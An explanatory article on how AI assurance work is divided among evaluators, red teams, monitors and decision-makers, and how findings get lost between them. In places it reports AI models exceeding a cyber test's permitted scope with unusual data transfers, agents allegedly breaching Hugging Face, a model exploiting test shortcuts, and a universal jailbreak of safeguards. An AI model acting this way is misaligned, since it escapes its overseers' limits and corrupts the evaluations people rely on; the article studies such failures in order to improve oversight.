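# Coordinating AI evaluators, red teams and monitors so that no responsibility is lost between them

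## The parties in AI assurance and what passes between them

AI assurance is the work of finding out whether an AI system is acceptably safe and giving others good reason to believe the answer. For the most capable models, this work is a long sequence of stages, called an assurance pipeline. Evaluators test the model before release, red teams try to break it, reviewers weigh the results, someone decides whether to release it to the public, and someone monitors it afterwards. Different teams usually run these stages, often from different organisations, such as the developer, a government institute, a non-profit laboratory or a security firm. Each team sees only part of the system for part of the time, so the pipeline depends about as much on what the teams tell one another as on how well each does its own work.

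### Who produces what

An evaluator measures what a model can do or tends to do, and judges what the measurement means. The people who must choose precautions need both the measurement and the judgement. OpenAI treated all three of its GPT-5.6 models as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card*, which describes the company's tests before release. OpenAI then matched that rating with safeguards around each model that limit what it does in use, such as classifiers that catch misuse.

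A red team attacks a system on purpose to find its failures. It hands over failures that others can reproduce, and the engineers who maintain the safeguards need them first. Evaluation and red teaming can't replace each other, though they are easily confused. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members, including the UK, the US and the European Union. Its guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), covers automated tests of capability and expressly excludes red teaming. A tester who followed it exactly would learn how good a model is at, say, finding software flaws, but almost nothing about whether its safeguards keep a criminal from using that skill.

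A monitor, which may be a person or a program, watches a running system for signs of danger and raises alerts. An incident responder receives the alerts and has to stop the harm, work out what happened and tell whoever else needs to know. These tasks can take very different amounts of time. On 25 July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, started a routine cyber evaluation. Three days later its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers. Some of the models had gone beyond the test's scope, meaning the targets, actions and network boundaries it permitted. Staff stopped the runs, isolated the machines and contained the activity within about an hour. One of the models was OpenAI's, and OpenAI (2026) dates the institute's message about it to 3 August, six days after the alert.

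The person who decides on release holds a decision right, the recognised power to make a given decision. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, describes how evidence reaches that person in its member companies. In-house teams first assess whether a model has crossed a threshold of dangerous capability. If it has, the developer adds mitigations and assesses whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Outside assessors can contribute at both stages, but the Forum says they complement a company's internal safety processes and governance rather than replace them. An outside evaluator who finds something alarming can report it, and sometimes publish it, but normally cannot block the release.

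### Why the work is split

Developers bring in outside parties partly for their expertise. A developer may employ nobody who can judge whether a laboratory protocol would help someone make a pathogen, and some of the relevant knowledge is classified. Developers also need the extra capacity. Testing work peaks before a launch, and after the launch there is far more to cover. Longpre estimated in *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* that about a billion people use these systems, in many languages that probably nobody on the internal teams speaks fluently.

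A developer that tests its own model lacks independence because it is also trying to sell the model. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call this a structural conflict of interest, and point to pressure on safety teams to narrow a test or sign off early to keep a launch on schedule. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that carry out outside assessments, so they could gain from this argument. But the developers' own Forum accepts a milder version, that outsiders can challenge assumptions insiders no longer notice.

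Confidentiality creates a need for outside evaluators but also limits what they can pass on. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, argues that it can't publish everything that bears on safety because some of it would help attackers and some is commercially sensitive. So it shows the material to outsiders, who publish conclusions without the secrets. A round-up by the UK AI Security Institute says the Canadian institute handles the limit on sharing by being open about a test's purpose and method while withholding details that would help an attacker. Brundage and colleagues likewise want boards and executives to get the full report and the public a redacted one. A single finding may therefore need two versions, and somebody has to make sure that the people who must repair the flaw get the full one.

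Testers vary in how independent they are of the developer. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 in-house, with its own staff and under its own rules. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, works on a developer's terms. It carries out narrow reviews for Anthropic and needs Anthropic's permission to publish the results, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, is the most independent of the three. Six of its researchers are embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with continuing access. They have Anthropic laptops, office space and internal tools, and Anthropic has given up the right to block what they publish. Anthropic may ask METR to remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data, but METR may say publicly what kind of information it removed and whether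 it agreed with the removal.

The label "third party" settles less than it seems to. In the broad sense a third-party evaluator is one organisationally separate from the developer, whether or not the developer pays it, and that takes in both SecureBio and METR. Longpre draws the line elsewhere. He counts AISI as a second party, and uses "third party" for the wider world of users, journalists and independent researchers. It is more informative to ask who chose the method and who can stop publication. OpenAI lets independent laboratories apply their own methods, as OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* explains, but even evaluators with similar titles can be doing quite different jobs. Take the four in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, announced in November 2026:

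- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to look for models that subvert their own controls. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) records its right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of the work.
- Transluce has six weeks to check how well OpenAI's in-house alignment evaluations capture behaviour such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
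- METR will run two assessments, of alignment and of monitoring, around OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, as reported in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, chiefly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish what it discovers.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the scheme gives them less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September.

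### One finding, from discovery to fix

A finding is a result that someone other than its discoverer may have to act on. A handoff is the point at which work, information or the duty to act passes from one party to another. AISI's test of the safeguards on GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, is an example short enough to follow from start to finish.

1. OpenAI hands AISI the work: a model to attack, and a set of malicious cyber requests that its safeguards ought to stop.
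2. AISI hands OpenAI the finding. Its red team has a universal jailbreak, a single attack that works on every one of those requests. Developing it took six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.
3. Inside OpenAI, whoever deals with outside testers hands the duty to repair the flaw to the people who maintain the safeguards. The press accounts pass over this step, but something like it must have happened, because OpenAI went on to update the safeguards several times.
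4. OpenAI hands the repaired system back to AISI for another test. Here the chain breaks. A configuration issue prevents the institute from verifying the final version.
5. The person who decides whether the model goes out, or stays out, should now receive the state of the finding: the flaw is real, OpenAI has changed the safeguards, and the finder has not confirmed that the change works.

A repair that no outsider has checked may be good, but the decision-maker doesn't know whether it is. The Decoder places the configuration issue in the deployed version, while Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* mentions an issue without saying where it was. The location matters to the decision-maker because a fault in a test copy calls for a new copy, whereas a fault in the product could mean that the public is using something other than what OpenAI designed.

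### What has to cross

The receiver needs to know which system and version a result applies to. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) explains that OpenAI generally treats its safety results for GPT-5.5 as good evidence about GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same model run with more parallel computation. OpenAI tests Pro separately where it judges that this setting could change the risk. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the assumptions behind every conclusion, and that a conclusion lapse when its assumptions stop holding.

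A test result means little unless the recipient also knows which tools, how much time and what computing budget were allowed, and which safeguards were in force. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that in one AISI cyber test, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. Anyone who receives only the low-budget score will underestimate what the model can do.

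What testers did not test is harder to remember because no result is attached to it. The international network asks evaluators to specify what they cover and acknowledge what they exclude. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of four developers, METR also assured readers that, apart from what it flagged, no redacted information had been important to its conclusions. Testing can also miss risks because it happens too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release, although some of the worst risks may arise long before then, during the developer's internal use. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to be an embedded evaluator, but the point about timing is hard to dispute, since a tester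 who first sees a model at the end can't report on what it did in the preceding months.

Last come the name of whoever must act and the date by which they must do it. OpenAI's playbook lists six things that an evaluation report should contain: the claim under test, the content of the tasks, the system, the budget, the methods that drew out the model's performance, and the checks on validity. It's a good list, and there is no name or date on it. That is reasonable for a published report, whose readers are mostly strangers. Inside a pipeline, though, a finding needs an owner, the one named person who must see it through to an answer. For the GPT-5.5 jailbreak, a complete handoff might have fitted into a few lines:

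> Expert attackers spent six hours testing GPT-5.5 in its safeguard configuration of 2 April, including on multi-turn agent tasks. They found one attack that worked on every malicious cyber request supplied. They did not try biological requests. The head of safeguards is to reply by 9 April, and AISI is to retest before release.

(The dates, the deadlines, the owner and the untested area are invented.)

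### Three senses of responsibility

Being responsible for a test can mean having a duty to carry it out, having to answer for the outcome, or being someone a court can order to pay. People often confuse these meanings, and outsourcing makes them easier to confuse.

Suppose the head of cyber risk at a developer must establish whether a new model can break into corporate networks, and hires a laboratory to test it. The laboratory tests last month's version by mistake, the result looks harmless, and the company releases a dangerous model. The laboratory has failed in its duty to do the task, and the head of cyber risk can fairly complain. But the head of cyber risk must still answer to the board for the outcome, and the laboratory's mistake is a poor excuse, because the laboratory never took on the job of checking that its report described the model about to ship.

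BABL AI's *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* sets out the formal roles in ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work other than financial audits. The responsible party owns the matter under examination. The measurer or evaluator, who may be a separate technical expert, measures it against criteria. Bringing in such an expert doesn't change who the responsible party is.

Legal liability depends on statutes, contracts and courts, and may not match how an organisation divides responsibility internally. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", including a breach of the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents that summer, ITPro reported. A company could lose such a case even if every employee had done the assigned task, or win it even if someone had clearly failed to do so.

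### How a finding gets lost

Some people who find a flaw in an AI system don't report it. According to Longpre, users, journalists and researchers tend to keep quiet because they don't know whom to tell, email one company, or post the flaw on social media before someone else does. Insiders can have stronger reasons for silence. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report. OpenAI disputes this. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak up. If he is right, findings may go unreported whatever the real reason for the dismissals.

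A finding can also lose its meaning as it passes between parties. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model can complete at a given reliability. According to OpenAI's playbook, the first estimate for GPT-5.4 was roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from exploiting shortcuts in the tests, and without those successes the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Both estimates come from the same runs. Someone who forwards the 13-hour figure without mentioning the shortcuts leads the reader to believe that the time horizon is more than twice as long as the lower estimate.

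A finding can also arrive intact but reach someone who has no duty or no power to act on it. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) records a version of this problem that Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, described at a 2024 workshop. A flaw in a model that other firms use through an interface affects the developer and every firm that builds on the model, and it isn't clear whom the finder should tell. One of those firms could switch off a feature in its own product, but it couldn't repair the model or warn the other firms' customers. The same problem can occur within a single company when an alert reaches a night-shift analyst who isn't authorized to stop the run. The analyst's only useful option is to escalate, which means passing the alert to someone with more authority or expertise. To do that, the analyst has to know who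 that person is and be able to reach them at that hour.

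## Why several checkers can all let the same danger through

Having several people check doesn't always catch a danger that one tester or analyst misses, or notices but fails to pass on. In 1994 two American fighter pilots over northern Iraq came upon two helicopters that each pilot had to identify for himself. The second pilot couldn't get a clear view and reported only that he saw two helicopters, as Carroll recounts in *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle* (2004). Each pilot assumed that the other had made the identification. They shot down both helicopters, which were American, and 26 people died.

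### The problem of many hands

When many people contribute to a decision in different ways, it is hard to hold any one of them responsible for the result. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands. He rejected the two usual answers, blaming whoever is at the top and blaming the organisation as a whole. He instead asked whether each person helped to cause the outcome and whether they acted willingly.

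That test works surprisingly well if the outcome is described narrowly. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, uses the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill as an example. Perhaps no individual caused "the environmental harm", but somebody may well have skipped a usual precaution in drilling the well. Executives also can't plead ignorance of the exact lapse if lapses of that kind are common enough to expect. Thompson criticises the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 for writing that "information was not shared" without saying who failed to share it. Readers who want to prevent the same failure can't tell from that sentence which office to redesign.

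Blaming individuals has limits, though. The harm can be far greater than anything one person did wrong. Also, the people who know about a defect may not have the power to fix it. For example, an outside evaluator can easily know about a defect when the release manager, who could fix it, does not.

Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher, applied the problem of many hands to computing in 1996. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) set out the four barriers to accountability she described and apply her argument to machine learning. The barriers are many hands, treating bugs as unavoidable, blaming the computer, and letting companies own software without answering for its effects. Some people choose the boundaries of an AI agent's test, and others have the job of watching it. This remains true when the agent takes actions that nobody ordered, which is when blaming the computer is especially tempting.

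### Layers with holes in them

People usually respond to human error by adding layers of defence. The psychologist James Reason pictured these layers as slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and an accident happens when a hazard passes through all the slices. Some holes are active failures, which are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the system. Others are latent conditions, such as understaffing, that result from how managers designed or run the system. Wiegmann, Wood and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the “Swiss Cheese Model” and Its Application to Patient Safety*, explain that Reason placed the barriers at four levels of an organisation, only one of which is unsafe acts.

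Reason wanted to move attention away from the person who made the last mistake. Reason's *Human error* (2000) contrasts a "person approach", which concentrates on the errors of nurses, surgeons and others on the front line, with a "system approach". The Swiss cheese model took about ten years to develop, according to Larouzee's *Good and bad reasons* (2020), and it has had its critics. Its weak point for AI assurance is the assumption that the holes very rarely line up, which is stated plainly in RCEMLearning's *Swiss Cheese Model*, a teaching page for emergency doctors.

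Gaps in different checks rarely line up if they are unrelated. A common-cause failure is one fault that makes several supposedly separate checks fail together. If a developer sends the same outdated model to three laboratories, all three can do excellent work and report on the wrong system. If all three rely on the developer's account of how customers will use the model, anything missing from that account will be missing from every report. An evaluator that serves several developers can also bring the same blind spot to all of them. Latent conditions are a likely source of such faults because they affect many layers at once. For example, a rushed launch shortens the evaluators' tests, the red team's attacks and the reviewers' reading time.

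Engineers have known about this problem for decades and often call it common-mode failure. Watson and Edwards (1979), in *Common-Mode Failures in Redundancy Systems*, drew on the nuclear, aviation and chemical industries. They had no doubt that people generally found it difficult to assess how such failures affect the reliability of safety systems with backups. This assessment is unlikely to be easier for AI evaluations, where the systems under test change every few months.

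### What shared misses and lost findings cost

Suppose that 1,000 dangerous flaws go through three checks, and that each check misses 10% of them. The percentages are invented, but comparing the rows shows how much the outcome depends on whether the checks miss the same flaws.

| Arrangement | Flaws that get through, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| The checks miss independently, and every finding leads to action | 1 |
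| A fifth of each check's misses are common to all three | about 21 |
| The checks miss independently, but only 70% of each check's findings lead to action | about 51 |
| Both of these faults together | about 65 |
| The checks miss independently, but one person receives all the findings and acts on only 70% of the flaws reported | about 301 |

If three checks each miss 10% of 1,000 flaws, and their misses are independent, the chance that all three miss a given flaw is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. But if 20 of the 100 flaws that each check misses are the same, those 20 escape all three. The other 80 misses in each check, if still independent, let through only about half a flaw more. The total is about 2%, some twenty times the rate for fully independent checks. A fourth check with the same blind spot would barely help, because it would miss the same 20 flaws.

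Lost findings do even more damage in this example. A check that detects 90% of flaws, and whose findings lead to action 70% of the time, stops 0.9 × 0.7 = 63% of them and lets through 37%. Three such checks together let through 0.37 cubed, or about 5%. Even perfect detection would only reduce this to 0.3 cubed, or 2.7%, if follow-up stayed at 70%. Keeping the original detectors and raising follow-up to 90% would reduce it to about 0.7%.

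Even the 5% assumes that each of the three findings has a separate chance of getting a response, which is often untrue. If all three laboratories report to the same overworked manager, who either deals with a flaw or doesn't, the second and third reports may add nothing. About 30% of flaws then still get through, even though the laboratories discover almost all of them.

### When everyone waits for someone else

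Follow-up can fail even if nobody is overworked, because each person who sees a danger may expect another to report it. Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, modelled this as a game in which one volunteer is enough to benefit the whole group, but anyone who volunteers gives something up. Suppose that evaluators in several organisations notice the same odd behaviour in a model. Everyone gains *b* if at least one of them raises the alarm. Anyone who raises it gives up a smaller amount, *c*, in time or perhaps in a client's goodwill. Each evaluator decides without knowing what the others will do.

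A person who is alone always acts, because *b* − *c* is better than nothing. With *N* people, let *q* be the probability that any one of them stays silent. Someone who acts gets *b* − *c* for certain. Someone who stays silent gets *b* unless all the other *N* − 1 people stay silent too. In an equilibrium where everybody behaves alike and sometimes acts, the two choices must be equally good, since otherwise everyone would switch to the better one:

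$$b - c = b\,(1 - q^{N-1})$$

This gives

$$q = (c/b)^{1/(N-1)}$$

and the alarm fails only if all *N* people stay silent, which happens with probability

$$q^N = (c/b)^{N/(N-1)}$$

If acting costs a fifth of what it brings each person, the results are as follows.

| People who could act | Chance that a given person acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
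| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |

Each added person makes the others less willing to speak up, and this slightly outweighs the chance that the new person will. As the group grows, the chance that nobody speaks up rises toward *c*/*b*, here 20%. In better equilibria, one person speaks up and the rest rely on that person. There are *N* of these, one for each possible volunteer, but a group usually can't reach one without coordination (Diekmann, 1993). Naming an owner in advance is one way to coordinate.

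The problem can persist even when some of the assumptions are relaxed. *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma* (Bergstrom, 2012) shows that larger groups still fail more often if only one of the volunteers has to do the job. Letting people watch one another doesn't remove the problem either. According to *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Weesie, 1994), they must then decide how long to wait in the hope that someone else goes first, and the delay itself does harm. With a running AI agent, a few minutes' delay could account for most of the harm. However, a larger group may become more likely to act if each volunteer's burden is much smaller when several come forward.

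The formula fits paid professionals less well. Their employer can pay them to report and discipline them for silence, and once silence leaves each person worse off than reporting, everyone reports and the dilemma disappears. They also meet repeatedly, keep rotas and can phone one another. But professionals can also have more to lose by speaking up. An evaluator may fear losing access to the next model, and an employee may fear dismissal. If what a person loses by reporting (*c*) exceeds the benefit (*b*), they stay silent even when nobody else could report. The formula is therefore better at showing what makes silence more or less likely than at predicting how often a real team will fail. It does suggest that reducing the loss from reporting is worthwhile. If that loss is 1% of the benefit instead of 20%, ten people all stay silent only 0.6% of the time.

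### Bystanders

Diekmann linked his game to "diffusion of responsibility", which John Darley and Bibb Latané had described in 1968. In their experiment, students sat in separate rooms and talked over an intercom with other participants, whose voices were recordings. They then heard one of the participants apparently have a seizure. Of the students who believed they alone could hear it, 85% went for help before the seizure ended. The share fell to 62% among those who thought one other person was listening, and to 31% among those who thought four others were.

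These figures are for individual listeners, but the victim needs only one of them to help. If the listeners had all been real and had decided independently, the chance that nobody helped would have been 15% with one listener, 14% with two and 16% with five. Adding four listeners would therefore have left the victim at about the same risk, neither safer nor in the greater danger that the game predicts.

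A later review of the experiments, *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011), found that people are less likely to help when others are present, but that this effect is weaker in plainly dangerous emergencies than in harmless ones. In an earlier experiment by Fischer, reported in The Psychologist, participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When the man was small, 50% of participants who were alone went to help, compared with 6% of those who had company. When he was large and frightening, 44% of those who were alone helped, compared with 40% of those who had company.

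Evidence from real street conflicts is more encouraging. In a 2020 paper, Richard Philpot and colleagues studied security-camera recordings of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten, and help was more likely when more bystanders were present. This is consistent with the laboratory work, since each person may be less inclined to act in a larger group even though it is more likely that someone will.

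Evaluators in different organisations are more like the students with the intercom than the witnesses to a street fight, who can all see the danger and whether anyone has stepped in. Evaluators may know that others have access to the same model without knowing what those others noticed or reported. The signal is also often ambiguous. An unusual data transfer, for example, could be an attack or a badly configured test. The comparison is loose, because intervening was not the bystanders' job, but it gives some reason to expect evaluators to hesitate more over an odd log entry than over an obvious attack.

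### Nurses who check each other's work

Hospitals offer closer evidence, because checking there is part of a professional's job. For decades children's hospitals have had a second nurse check many medicines before the first nurse gives them. In 2016 trained observers at a children's hospital in Sydney shadowed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. A reviewer who didn't know which doses had received a second check then compared the observations with the patients' records. The hospital's policy explicitly barred the two nurses from telling each other the details beforehand.

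The policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. The nurses nearly always carried one out, but it was independent in only 36 cases (1%). In 92.5% of cases it was "primed", meaning that the first nurse told the second something the second was supposed to verify. The remaining checks were incomplete or missing. There were 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 per 100 without, counting departures from hospital procedure as well as wrong drugs and doses. After adjusting for differences between nurses, patients and wards, the researchers found no significant link between double-checking and either the number of errors or their potential severity. Each check took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes, which cost the hospital roughly 2.7 million Australian dollars a year.

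Double-checking had better results when it was optional. Nurses chose to double-check 416 of the 1,577 doses that didn't require it, and there were 29 errors per 100 of these doses, compared with 37 per 100 of the other optional doses. Perhaps a nurse who asks for help with a doubtful calculation gets a more attentive check than one who goes through a routine dozens of times a week. But the study was observational, so the two sets of doses may have differed in other ways.

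The nurses hardly ever checked independently, so we can't conclude that independent checking fails. In a separate simulation with planted errors, 7 of 21 pairs assigned to double-check noticed them, compared with 2 pairs in the single-check group. The second check seems to have helped there, but most pairs still missed the errors, and sometimes the second nurse wrongly reassured a worried colleague.

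An evaluator who reads another laboratory's conclusion before testing is much like a primed nurse. The second report may agree with the first because both are right, or because the second team looked where the first had looked. A reader who sees only the two conclusions can't tell which. People's beliefs about their backups also matter. Conte and Jacobs, in *Redundant systems influences on performance*, gave people a routine error-checking task and found that a backup could strengthen or obscure accountability, depending on its status.

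### Can another checker make things worse?

An extra checker can be harmful, not just useless. After the attacks of September 2001, many experts called for more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that adding guards could increase the risks they were meant to reduce.

Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* sets out Sagan's three mechanisms by which adding safeguards can backfire. The first is that each added component could have a fault that disables the whole system. A second aircraft engine protects against the first one stopping, but it could also catch fire and bring down the plane. Similarly, an extra guard could secretly work for the attackers. The second mechanism is shirking, where people relax because they count on others. The third is overcompensation, where managers who feel safer take greater risks. For example, an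 AI developer might release a more dangerous model because three outside laboratories have looked at it.

Whether these mechanisms outweigh the benefit of another guard depends on their strength. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, illustrated this by reworking one of Sagan's examples, in which a single guard is 75% effective and every additional guard lowers the effectiveness of each by 15 percentage points. If the guards otherwise succeed or fail independently, two guards stop 84% of attacks, five stop only 56%, and six stop none. Bunn then multiplied each guard's effectiveness by 0.85 for every additional guard instead of subtracting 15 points. With this change, the share of attacks stopped reaches about 92% with five guards and declines only slowly after that. With a multiplier of 0.95, it climbs to nearly 100% and stays there for as many guards as Bunn plotted.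 There was no public data to show which curve was right, so Sagan showed that extra guards can backfire, but not that they usually do.

In Ghaffarzadegan's own simulation, infiltration appeared to be the main danger. Shirking alone wasted guards without reducing security, although it made the damage from infiltrators worse. That result depends on assuming that each guard stays at least 55% effective, however many guards there are. Still, it fits the earlier arithmetic, in which adding a weak check does little good and a shared fault can undo the benefit of several good checks. The remedy that worked in the simulation was to increase the capacity to supervise guards along with their number.

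However, *high-reliability theorists*, who study organisations that run dangerous operations with few accidents, favour redundancy because any single part can fail. *Social Redundancy in Cross-Collaboration* explains that they distinguish duplication, where two units perform the same function, from overlap, where two units have some areas in common. Bunn adds that a larger guard force can use a two-person rule, so that no guard is ever alone where a single traitor could cause a catastrophe. A small force may not have enough people to do this.

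The two-person rule gives each person a definite task. The helicopter pilots also had definite tasks on paper, but there was no step at which someone would have noticed that the second pilot hadn't done his. Thompson reaches a similar view in his work on responsibility. He admits that his remedy for the problem of many hands adds more people, but he would give them precisely defined duties, and some would have to monitor the organisation's structure and correct its defects. In AI assurance, a third laboratory running the same tests on the same copy of a model may add little. Someone assigned to confirm that the tested copy is the one going on sale, and that each earlier finding has been answered, could catch failures that all three laboratories would miss.

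## Giving every risk a named owner before testing starts

A developer can draw up a responsibility map to make sure that somebody has each of these checking jobs. The map is a table with a row for each risk of a planned release and a column for each stage of the work: set-up, test, decision, release, monitoring and response. Each cell lists one owner, who has the decision rights that go with it, and a deputy for when the owner is away.

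It helps to fill in the table before testing starts. Nobody knows yet which cells will bring trouble, so people have less reason to avoid taking them on. The developer can also still write an owner's rights into its contracts with outside laboratories. If the person who will monitor for a risk after release already has the job, they can ask the testers to record what the dangerous behaviour looks like in the logs.

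### A map for one release

Suppose a developer is about to test Heron, an AI agent that writes and runs software for business customers. The staff pick four risks and word each as an event. "Cyber risk" would be too vague, because nobody could tell whether its owner had dealt with it. This is their first draft of the list, with each owner's deputy in brackets.

| Risk | Set-up | Test | Decision | Release | Monitoring | Response |
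|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A customer uses Heron to break into a network | Osei (Lind) | Osei (Lind) | Chen (Duarte) | Reyes (Shah) | Novak (Bell) | Farah (Kim) |
| Heron helps someone make a pathogen | Brandt (Wu) | Brandt (Wu) | Chen (Duarte) | Reyes (Shah) | | Farah (Kim) |
| Heron goes beyond the limits its user has set | Ito (Sand) and Osei (Lind) | Ito (Sand) | Chen (Duarte) | Reyes (Shah) | Novak (Bell) | Farah (Kim) |
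| Heron shows one customer's data to another | Malik (Ruiz) | Malik (Ruiz) | Chen (Duarte) | Reyes (Shah) | Novak (Bell) | Farah (Kim) |

Osei is head of cyber risk, Brandt of biosecurity, Ito of agent safety and Malik of privacy. Chen is the chief technology officer. Reyes manages launches, Novak runs monitoring and Farah leads incident response. The staff list decision rights separately by stage because they would clutter the table.

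| Stage | What the owner must make sure of | What the owner may do without asking |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up | The test machines and permitted targets match the plan | Delay the start |
| Test | The test covers the risk, and Chen gets the results | Stop the test |
| Decision | Every finding has an answer | Block the release |
| Release | The version going out is the one the testers saw | Postpone the launch |
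| Monitoring | Someone looks for the risk in real use | Suspend a customer's account |
| Response | The harm stops, and the people affected hear about it | Switch Heron off |

An outside laboratory will run the test for network break-ins, but Osei is still the named owner of that cell in the map, because hiring a laboratory doesn't change who answers for the risk. The Australian Department of Finance's *RMG 211*, guidance for government bodies, similarly distinguishes risk owners, who are accountable for managing a risk, from control owners, who keep a particular safeguard working. The laboratory needs a named person responsible for its own tasks, such as securing its machines. Osei has no authority over that person, so the contract should let Osei see proof that the machines are ready before handing over the model, and withdraw the model if something goes wrong.

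### Looking for gaps in the map

In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, Jonas Schuett (2022) describes three ways an AI company can fail to cover a risk: nobody is responsible for it, it is unclear who is, or the responsible person lacks the expertise, information or time to manage it. Heron's draft map has all of these faults.

The empty cell is the easiest to see. It means that nobody will monitor for biological misuse after release. Brandt assumed that Novak's team would do it, since the team already watches customers' accounts, and Novak assumed that anything to do with biology belonged to Brandt. A similar misunderstanding helped to destroy a Milstar satellite and the rocket carrying it. *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson's book on accidents in complex systems, explains that a data file for steering the rocket contained a typing error. The developers missed it partly because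 each thought that someone else was testing the software with the real file, when nobody was. In Heron's case, the quickest repair would be to write Novak's name in the empty cell, but Novak's team has no biologist, so the risk still wouldn't be properly covered. Brandt becomes the owner instead, with Wu as deputy.

Another cell has two owners. Ito designed the test of whether Heron goes beyond its user's limits, and Osei's engineers built the machines for it. Each could reasonably expect the other to confirm that the machines can't reach the internet, and unverified internet isolation was a real problem in tests by the security firm Irregular. Having two owners recreates the volunteer's dilemma, so the staff make Ito the sole owner. Osei's engineers still do the check and report the result to Ito.

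An owner without the power to act is harder to spot, because the cell has a name in it. Reyes must confirm that the release version is the one the testers saw, but only Chen can postpone a launch at this company. If the versions turn out to differ on launch morning while Chen is on a plane, Reyes can only send a message. Every row in the release column has the same problem. To find it, the staff have to ask Reyes what he or she can actually do, check who can operate the release system, and compare the answers with the list of rights. Chen then gives Reyes the right to postpone any launch by two days.

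All 24 cells now have a single owner with the power to act, but Chen, Reyes and Farah each own four. That is reasonable for Chen, who makes one decision about the whole release. But Farah would become a bottleneck if two incidents happened on the same night, so Kim needs to be ready to run an incident alone, not just cover for holidays.

### Other ways of assigning duties

Many organisations use a RACI chart, which lists tasks and marks each person as responsible (does the task), accountable (answers for it), consulted or informed. Each task should usually have only one accountable person. The chart clearly distinguishes the engineer who runs a test from the manager who answers for it, and shows who needs to hear the result. However, it covers only the tasks somebody thought to list, and the accountable person may have no power to stop anything.

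Vague task names can also hide an overlap. In *RACI Matrix*, an example set of roles for financial firms that use AI agents, the platform administrator handles "audit logging setup and retention", while the compliance administrator handles "audit log management" and "data retention policies". An outsider can't tell which of them should notice if the system deletes logs too early, though the two administrators may know.

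The *three lines of defence* model divides duties by department instead of by task. The first line is the managers who build and sell a product, and they manage its risks. The second line, such as a risk or compliance team, helps and challenges them. The third line, internal audit, checks the other two and reports to the board. Schuett adapts this model to AI developers. A research lead or product manager would manage the risks of a particular model under a senior executive such as the chief technology officer, and internal audit could commission outside audits or red teams.

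Unlike the Heron map, this model addresses the problem that an owner may want the launch to go ahead, as Chen probably does. Internal audit gives the board information that hasn't come through Chen, and it could also check the map. Outside evaluators can inform the board too, but Schuett sees them as a complement to internal audit because they may lack context and usually see the company only at one point in time.

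The three lines model helps less with individual handoffs, since a company can have all three lines and still leave nobody watching for biological misuse. Critics have also pointed out that the second line may not realise it sees only what the first line chooses to show it. Others think the model creates a false sense of security because so many people seem to be in charge. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. He still expects it to uncover some gaps at AI companies, which seems fair.

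Nancy Leveson, an engineer, starts from the running system rather than the organisation chart. She explains in the *STPA Handbook* that accidents can happen when parts that all work properly interact unsafely. She calls any person or program that keeps a process safe a *controller*. A controller needs a goal, a way to act on the process, a way to observe it, and an accurate picture of how it works. These four requirements are a useful test of whether a risk's owner can manage it. In the draft map, Reyes had a goal, could observe the version numbers and understood the release process, but had no way to act. Novak could have suspended the account of someone asking about pathogens, but wouldn't have known which questions were dangerous.

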